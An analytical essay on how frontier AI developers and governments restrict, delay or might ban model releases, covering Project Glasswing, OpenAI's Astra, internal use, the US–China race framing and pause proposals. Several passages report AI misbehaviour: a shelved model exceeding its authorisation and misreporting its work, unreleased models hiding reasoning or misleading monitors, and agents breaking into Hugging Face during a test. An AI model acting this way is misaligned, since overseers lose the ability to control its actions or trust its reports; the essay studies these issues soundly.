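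*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI against the objection that society had survived Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

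The idea still spread. In a follow-up after six months, OpenAI noted that Hugging Face and the Grover team had also held back their largest models, though the Grover team published its weights some months later. Whether or not the delay improved security, it gave other developers a precedent for an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

Staged release also has two practical problems. The first is that models can leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. The second is that the developer chooses who gets early access. An auditor who hopes to be invited again has a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users.

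### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers have patched the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, so outsiders can check those more easily than the claim about thousands. There is a separate dispute about how much the company's tests prove.

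Anthropic limited access to the model through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. The partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

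Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It aimed to eventually offer models of this class widely, after testing new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic reported that day that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than on finding them. This somewhat weakens the case for giving defenders a head start. If attackers get a comparable model before the maintainers catch up, the defenders will have used part of that head start to find many flaws that remain unfixed. Giving more organisations access to search for flaws would do little to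 solve this unless they also helped with repairs.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, each of which had to meet security requirements. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Each new participant can protect its own systems, but somebody could also steal or misuse its account. Firms without access may be at a disadvantage against competitors that have it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets access to frontier models "a new form of power". It expresses unease about private companies holding that power, and no less about a government forcing a company to sell.

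Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the medium term. On 6 October it instead expanded its own verification programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access. Members of Project Glasswing, which had begun as an emergency measure, moved into one of the tiers.

### From exception to routine

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, but it restricted a set of abilities instead of the whole model. The company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework, define a "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not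 rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had.

Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model anyway. Ordinary users would get a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, while a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters check for requests that the model fails to refuse. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The company admitted that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

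In 2019 OpenAI could limit access only by withholding a file. With Astra it could sell the model to millions of people and withhold particular kinds of help from most of them. A developer now gives up much less by restricting access, which is probably one reason the practice became routine so quickly. Anthropic had done something similar in June, when it routed some security questions away from its public model, Fable 5, and reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. However, this approach works only as well as the filters and vetting, and anyone who publishes a model's weights cannot use it.

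OpenAI's next decision was also to hold back a model, but for a different reason. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model in some cases turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

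The argument for keeping models out of the wrong hands does not cover a model that exceeds its instructions, which is a problem for honest users too. Vetting users would not solve that problem, and neither would giving defenders a head start. Delaying such a model is more like a car maker postponing a car with unreliable brakes than like software disclosure.

### The charge that danger sells

Many people suspect that a company which calls its own product dangerous is advertising it. AInauten's *Too powerful for the public* summarises an article on what it calls Anthropic's "bid to win the AI publicity war". Sceptics in the article call the withholding of Mythos Preview hype to lure investment. The circumstances lent this suspicion some support. Fortune put Anthropic's value at about $380 billion and reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That same week, the US treasury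 secretary summoned the heads of major banks to discuss the model, which gave it attention that few product launches get. The lobbying that followed suggests that scarcity also raised demand, and participants were to pay for the model once their credits ran out.

On the other side, Anthropic gave up the revenue from general sales of its strongest model. Nobody outside the company knows how much, and $100 million in credits for its own service costs it less than $100 million in cash. Google and Microsoft also joined the project, though they develop competing models and would seem to have little reason to advertise a rival's empty claim. But both sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, as Amazon does, so they were not disinterested. The patched flaws are better evidence, because whether OpenBSD had a flaw doesn't depend on who profits from the news.

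The charge of exaggeration fits some decisions much worse than others. A company might impress investors by announcing that its model is brilliant at hacking, but it gains less by announcing that its model misreports its own work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies also make danger claims where exaggeration is less useful. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus for investors. This is hardly a sales pitch, though it shows little about what Anthropic's managers believe, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

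A danger can be real and also make good publicity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure governments about risk while convincing Wall Street that their businesses are growing fast. The charge that a company is seeking publicity is a good reason to want outside tests of its claims, but not to assume the claims are false.

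Another problem is that people sometimes attribute claims of danger to companies that have not made them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, apparently stronger than Mythos 5, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. Yet OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives increased concern about risk as the reason for withholding it. The entry apparently reflects an assumption that companies withhold models because they are too dangerous to release.

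### When the danger begins inside the company

By November, some people at the leading companies wanted to go further than tiers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them misleading accounts of it.

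The debate was about whether to keep future frontier models internal rather than release them to the public, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Mills writes that "many employees" no longer believed the models could be released safely, but gives no count, and people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. The article is good evidence that the debate took place, but it does not establish that most staff at either company favoured keeping models internal.

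OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the premise, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of models.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test, supports that answer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never released or publicly named one of the models that played a key part, and it did not learn of the break-in until a week later. Keeping a model off the market offers no protection against such an incident. OpenAI now restricts access well before release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), a model must pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff may use it.

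Internal use can also be extensive. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, multi-step tasks and producing data. The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Internal users can include contractors as well as employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters that stop its models helping to build biological weapons, over a period that ended in April 2026. Someone who studied only Anthropic's terms for public release would have missed this.

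Internal use can still be less dangerous than release, because a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and criminals can't simply open an account. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to resist a rule that would end sales of its best models, since it earns its money by selling access. But keeping a model internal has safety drawbacks too. Customers and independent researchers no longer find faults in it, and only the company can use a system that may be far ahead of anything its competitors or its government can buy.

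In Bacchi's terms, a proposal to restrict release represents the problem as outsiders getting hold of the model. The reactions to Mills's article show how easily people adopt that view. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that companies should not release technology they cannot control. A company could follow her advice and still run the uncontrolled model internally. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo told the companies to "Pull the plug", which would cover internal use too.

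A law that applies only when a developer releases a model would not cover training or internal use. To close this gap, legislators could require checks before internal use, limits on which staff may run a model and with what tools, or access for outside inspectors during training. These measures are consistent with what supporters of limited access believe about dangerous capabilities, but they seldom come up in debates about whether to release a model.

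## The case from rivalry and national security

Companies that limit access to a dangerous model usually choose the users themselves. People who argue from national rivalry think governments must make this choice because it is too important to leave to a company. In their view, states and firms are competing for a technology that could let one country dominate the rest, and a country that holds back alone will lose. Donald Trump expressed this view of the stakes in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the remark as an example of a belief they consider dangerous.

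### Why holding back looks reckless

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this argument the "dominance doctrine". It starts from the prediction that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Progress will then depend on how good a country's best system is, so the leading country will improve fastest and its lead will grow. It can use that advantage to develop new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, or missile defences good enough to make a nuclear arsenal useless. Eventually it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, a position that strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

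Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in a 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, would bring decisive military and economic power, and that China could still build it first. Anyone who accepts both claims has good reason to fear being even a few months behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the essay's conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, but report that it influenced policy circles in Washington. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most mental work.

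Politicians of both parties have used similar language. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer's warning that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. It also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who told his department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment between AI and people.

Aschenbrenner thought that racing could also serve safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down for careful work without falling behind, which a country level with its rival can't do. In his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for rules against proliferation. Rendall and colleagues object that this depends on China waiting without attacking and on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety. The lead also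 has to be large enough. If Chinese developers trail by only a few months, as most estimates from 2026 suggest, a single long pause for testing could use up the lead.

Which risks seem acceptable changes when people compare them with defeat by a rival. A delay that looks sensible next to a safer launch can look like surrender if the alternative is a Chinese victory. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

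### Runners, a finish line and a prize

The first difficulty with the race metaphor is that it may refer to two races. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes one among a handful of companies and another between the United States and China. A government can slow all the companies under its jurisdiction at once, so that none falls behind the others. Only the race with China puts the United States at a disadvantage if it holds back alone.

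Companies often cite the race with China when they want to avoid rules that would slow their race with each other. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. A campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The warning could have been right, but to assess it, a legislator would need to know how many months the tests would take and how far behind China was.

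The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 invites comparison with the space race, which ended with astronauts on the Moon. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such endpoint, because countries will go on adding capabilities and copying each other's. The best candidate is the moment when AI starts to improve itself, but they doubt that even this would put the leader permanently out of reach, since returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit growth.

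Whether a lead in AI is decisive depends on what the leader can do before its rival reaches the same point. Suppose the rival follows the same path four months later. When the leader speeds up, the gap in capability widens, but the rival is still four months behind and will soon speed up too. At today's pace, the leader might get slightly better missile software in those four months. If AI squeezed decades of weapons research into the same period, the leader might be able to disarm its rival before the rival's own acceleration began.

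The finish line therefore depends on extremely fast progress, and on the leader turning that progress into working weapons before the rival catches up, then using them or credibly threatening to. Arbel and Tokson argue that if "winning" means subduing a peaceful competitor, politicians should say so openly. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

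People also disagree about what the winner of an AI race would gain. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, which it compares to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. The economic advantage of coming first may not last long, because customers can switch to a cheaper model and knowledge spreads fast. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

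Arbel and Tokson use this case to argue that racing ahead can also speed up competitors. They admit that some leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that can't be learned from a paper. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, takes the opposite view and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. The two sources may disagree partly because they look at different things. A rival can copy an algorithm in months, but copying a chip factory or a large set of data centres takes much longer.

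### Talk of a race and an actual race

Even if the prize were real, there would be no race unless at least two countries tried to win it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. These risks include developers cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced ambitious goals. But they also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation.

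The remedy depends on whether the race is real or only perceived. If two countries are racing, describing the situation differently won't stop them, and they would need an agreement that each could check. If one country only believes that the other is racing, better information might be enough. A false belief can still do damage, for example by persuading a legislature to drop a safety rule it would otherwise have passed.

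Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had listed some of the assumptions as open questions in slides for a talk (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019). He asked whether there was room for many winners and whether anyone could gain an unassailable lead, and added that "beliefs matter". His later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is much more critical of the story about China. In a line quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But in a passage of the chapter that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

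China's published plans mostly support him. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as it would need to for a state project on the scale Americans imagine. Chinese funding is also smaller. The developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

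This is better evidence about China's official priorities than about what its leaders might be planning in private, since a government would be unlikely to put a secret programme in a five-year plan. Several Chinese chief executives, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, also say they want to build AGI. The launch of Kimi K3 in July, after the article appeared, showed that Chinese companies can come close to the frontier whether or not their government has ordered them to. The Transformer article isn't an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its writer based it on a paper the two of them wrote together. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder had supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy.

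Commercial interest is easier to document. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. Commercial interest is a reason to check companies' claims about China, as it is for their claims of danger, but it is not a reason to assume the claims are false.

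Arbel and Tokson worry that the arms race framing could be self-fulfilling. They describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look to the other like preparations for attack. American investment would alarm China, whose response would seem to confirm the original fear. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge that makes the same point and adds that the framing narrows political choices.

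The evidence for this loop is thin so far. The best example in Transformer is from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the American plan's talk of "global dominance" made it hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark can't show that China changed a policy. There is also some evidence that China influenced the United States, since American alarm began in 2017 after China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

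### Securitisation and the orders of June 2026

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of security, which is a separate question from how dangerous it is. They called this process securitisation. A speaker, usually someone in authority, claims that something threatens the survival of a state or of something else people value. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures outside the usual rules. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only attempted securitisation.

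*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, applies the concept to two American measures of June 2026. The first, an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to give the government a preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. The second was a letter of 12 June in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier.

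| Element of the theory | Executive order of 2 June | Access order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The president | The commerce secretary |
| Claimed threat | Capabilities above a secret threshold | Adversaries exploiting a jailbreak in technology "essential to the national security" |
| Audience | Developers, whose cooperation is voluntary | Unclear; Anthropic had to comply whether or not it agreed |
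| Exceptional measure | A government preview on criteria that outsiders can't see | A ban on users by nationality |

The executive order fits the theory only loosely. Governments elsewhere also inspect models, and RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Office can demand access for its own evaluations. But the AI Office's powers come from a published law, so developers can read when they apply and argue about them. The American order is unusual for its secrecy, which prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

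The order of 12 June was much more forceful. Anthropic couldn't practically check every user's nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web describes the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips. Anthropic called it disproportionate, arguing that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability in question and that the precedent could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

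About 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, then asked the government to reverse the order. They complained that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The order may also have helped a competitor. Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, although the model itself may account for some of that.

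On a strict reading of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, this was an attempt at securitisation but probably not a complete case. The stated danger concerned national security, but a jailbreak in a commercial model falls short of a threat to the nation's survival. The experts who spoke up mostly rejected the claim. Anthropic obeyed the order, but because the order was legally binding, its compliance is weak evidence that it was persuaded. The measure was arguably not even exceptional, since export control is an established power that the government applied to a new kind of product.

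RUSI uses the term more broadly, to mean that decisions about access gradually move out of open politics. It counts changes in vocabulary as signs of this, such as Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The order is a good example in this broader sense, because a few officials and one company decided who could use a widely sold product, without a public hearing or published criteria.

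Anthropic later restored access. While the models were still suspended, the company and the White House began work on a framework for judging how serious a model's flaws are. If the government publishes the criteria, as RUSI recommends, the framework could return the question to ordinary rule-making. Otherwise, the next company to receive a letter will have no better grounds for an appeal than Anthropic had.

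The episode also made it look more realistic for a state to withdraw a hosted model, because a government had cut off two of the most advanced models worldwide with a single letter. The same letter would have achieved little against an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

### The same rivalry, opposite decisions

The order of 12 June treated American models as something to keep from foreigners. Many people who share its premise instead want to give foreigners as many American models as possible. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". An October 2025 article in Phenomenal World describes the administration's priority as exporting that stack, from chips to foundation models. The open letter of July 2026 applied the idea to published weights and put "American AI Leadership"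 in its title.

RUSI provides some evidence for the second policy. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. A country that can't get a good American model on reliable terms can use a Chinese one instead.

The two policies depend on different beliefs about what AI will bring. If it may soon bring a military breakthrough, every foreign user is a possible leak. If AI is closer to an ordinary industry, the greater danger is that the rest of the world builds on a competitor's products. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, rejected the first belief when he called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts something like the first belief. In a January 2025 essay on export controls,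 which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

People disagree about chips in the same way. Amodei wants to restrict sales to China, while Nvidia argues that America "wins" by sharing its technology. So a speaker who says that America must beat China could want to publish a model, sell it or withhold it.

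The argument from adoption also supports open weights less directly than it seems to. An American company could win foreign customers by selling cheap access to a hosted model while still refusing access to the Chinese army. Once it publishes the weights, the Chinese army can get them too. Published weights do protect foreign customers from an American cut-off, and this became much easier to advertise after 12 June, because the government had just shown customers the risk. A government might reasonably try to combine the two policies by encouraging companies to publish older models while it guards the newest. It would then have to decide when a model is old enough to publish, which depends more on capability and defences than on China.

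### The realist reply and the talks with China

Realist scholars of international relations argue that states have no higher authority to protect them, so they must watch each other's power whatever their leaders say. On this view, critics of the race metaphor mistake an effect of rivalry for its cause, and a government that stopped saying "race" would still face the same China. The events of 2026 give this some support. Zhang (2026), writing in May before a meeting of the two countries' leaders, describes both governments as staking out positions over chips, models and standards. On 30 April, American regulators had tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing had protested. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its models.

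The reply is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the rivalry is invented, but a weaker argument that the two countries must race to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) distinguish that race from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage, and argue that a country can pursue the advantage without joining the race. Even a selfish state has reason to avoid a race it might win, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains no power over the others and may be the first to suffer. Rendall and colleagues conclude that both governments have a vital interest in preventing such a race.

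A shared interest doesn't guarantee an agreement, because each side could cheat. Missiles are fairly easy to count, but a training run can look like any other work in a data centre. Rendall and colleagues therefore treat verification as a key problem, and they expect better algorithms to make limits on hardware less effective over time. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. These obstacles are serious reasons to think cooperation is difficult, but the race metaphor can make it seem foolish even to try.

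In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The Chinese name better fits Beijing's plans, which treat AI as a general technology. But the difference may not mean much, since Reuters reported that Beijing also said it valued Washington's term.

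Arbel and Tokson wrote in May that cooperation on safety is inconceivable if the only question is who crosses the finish line first. The September agreement counts against the strongest form of that claim, because Trump agreed to talk less than two weeks after boasting of leading China. But neither side has to slow down to report incidents, and on 29 September Trump promised never to hold the technology back, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. A realist could fairly compare the new channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow kept open while they continued building missiles. The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. If they discuss limits on training and how to check them, that will be much harder to reconcile with the view that neither side can risk holding back.

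## The case that AI development can be slowed or banned

Realists expect rival states to keep building advanced AI because none can trust the others to stop. Some researchers, legislators and employees of AI companies think people who make this prediction help it come true. In their view, AI advances because particular people decide to fund, train and sell it, and those people could decide otherwise, as others have with earlier technologies. If everyone calls restraint impossible, few people will work on the laws, inspections and treaties it would require.

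### Katja Grace's argument

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, addressed people who already feared that AI might wipe out humanity. Many of them had spent years on plans for a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet they thought it too ambitious to try to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Grace thought both projects should be judged by the same standard. She had no strong view on whether to slow AI down, but her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

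She uses "slowing down" to include cutting the money and effort spent on AI in general, moving people from riskier work to safer work, and halting one category of system until there are strong reasons to think it is safe. If a system could never be safe, halting it would amount to a permanent ban.

Grace disputes the idea that technology follows an inevitable path. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including gene drives, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace says her list is a set of guesses, and some entries have other explanations. Nuclear power,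 for example, also became expensive. But a few solid cases are enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable.

Much of Grace's essay is about why people around her had barely discussed slowing AI down. When they heard "slow down AI", they pictured sabotage or a world government and dismissed the idea before considering more ordinary options, such as lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. They described campaigning for caution as "defecting" against friends in AI research, a game theory term that also suggests betrayal. They said that "we" could not slow down because China would not, without noticing that China could then propose a mutual slowdown. Grace is describing her own part of the AI safety community rather than reporting a survey, but hers is a rare first-hand account of people failing to consider an option that nobody had refuted.

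### When racing pays

Grace tests the race argument with simple games. Two players each own goods worth ten units, and building AI uses up one unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes the other's goods. If building destroys the world, both lose everything. The table shows one player's average result.

| Chance that building destroys the world | Both build | Only the rival builds | Only this player builds | Neither builds |
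|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −10 | +9 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

If there is no risk of destruction, a player does better by building, no matter what the rival does. If destruction is certain, a player does better by holding back. At a 50% risk, the best choice is to copy the rival, so two players who could trust each other would both hold back.

With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of destruction passes 45%. That threshold assumes extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. On that assumption, a survey reported by Grace would seem to favour racing, since the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. If the players consider extinction ten times worse than losing, the threshold falls to about 8%, within that range. Whether racing is worthwhile therefore depends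 on how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than defeat, and someone who calls the situation an arms race has already assumed an answer to both.

Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. In a more detailed model, she assumes that each side's safety work partly protects the other. A player who faces a 7% chance of doom from unsafe AI and an opponent racing at full speed can still do best by going as slowly as possible. She concludes only that it is far from obvious whether to race.

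### What the pause, pacing and ban texts ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025.

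Proposals to slow or ban AI development multiplied in 2026. In March, Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee. Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Another bill appeared that month, sponsored in the House of Representatives by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Sanders and Casar summarise it on a single page in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits on AI development.

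| Text | What it asks for | Who must act | What would end the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | At least six months, for work on shared safety rules |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Not named | Broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support |
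| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | No new data centres | Congress and the president | A law that protects the public from AI's dangers |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | The US government, with other countries | Nothing to end, since it restricts nobody |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, common standards and limits on speed | Companies first, then democratic governments, then all governments | No fixed end |
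| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Congress and the president, then a new federal department | For the pause, a working department with safety rules; for the ban, nothing |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Common limits on how capable models become | AI developers | A milestone in monitoring AI, not yet chosen |

### What "pace" gained and gave up

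The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" won support inside the AI companies that earlier calls had lacked. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names five days after publication, among them Amodei and Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nine months earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

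The word "pace" probably helped, since it implies that development will continue. But the request was also much weaker. The signatories asked for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so an engineer who wanted to stop at once and an executive who expected to carry on could both sign. Circumstances had also changed, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said he felt that breach "viscerally" and later said that developers "may have to pace" AI. The list of names is therefore not enough to tell how much of the support was due to the wording.

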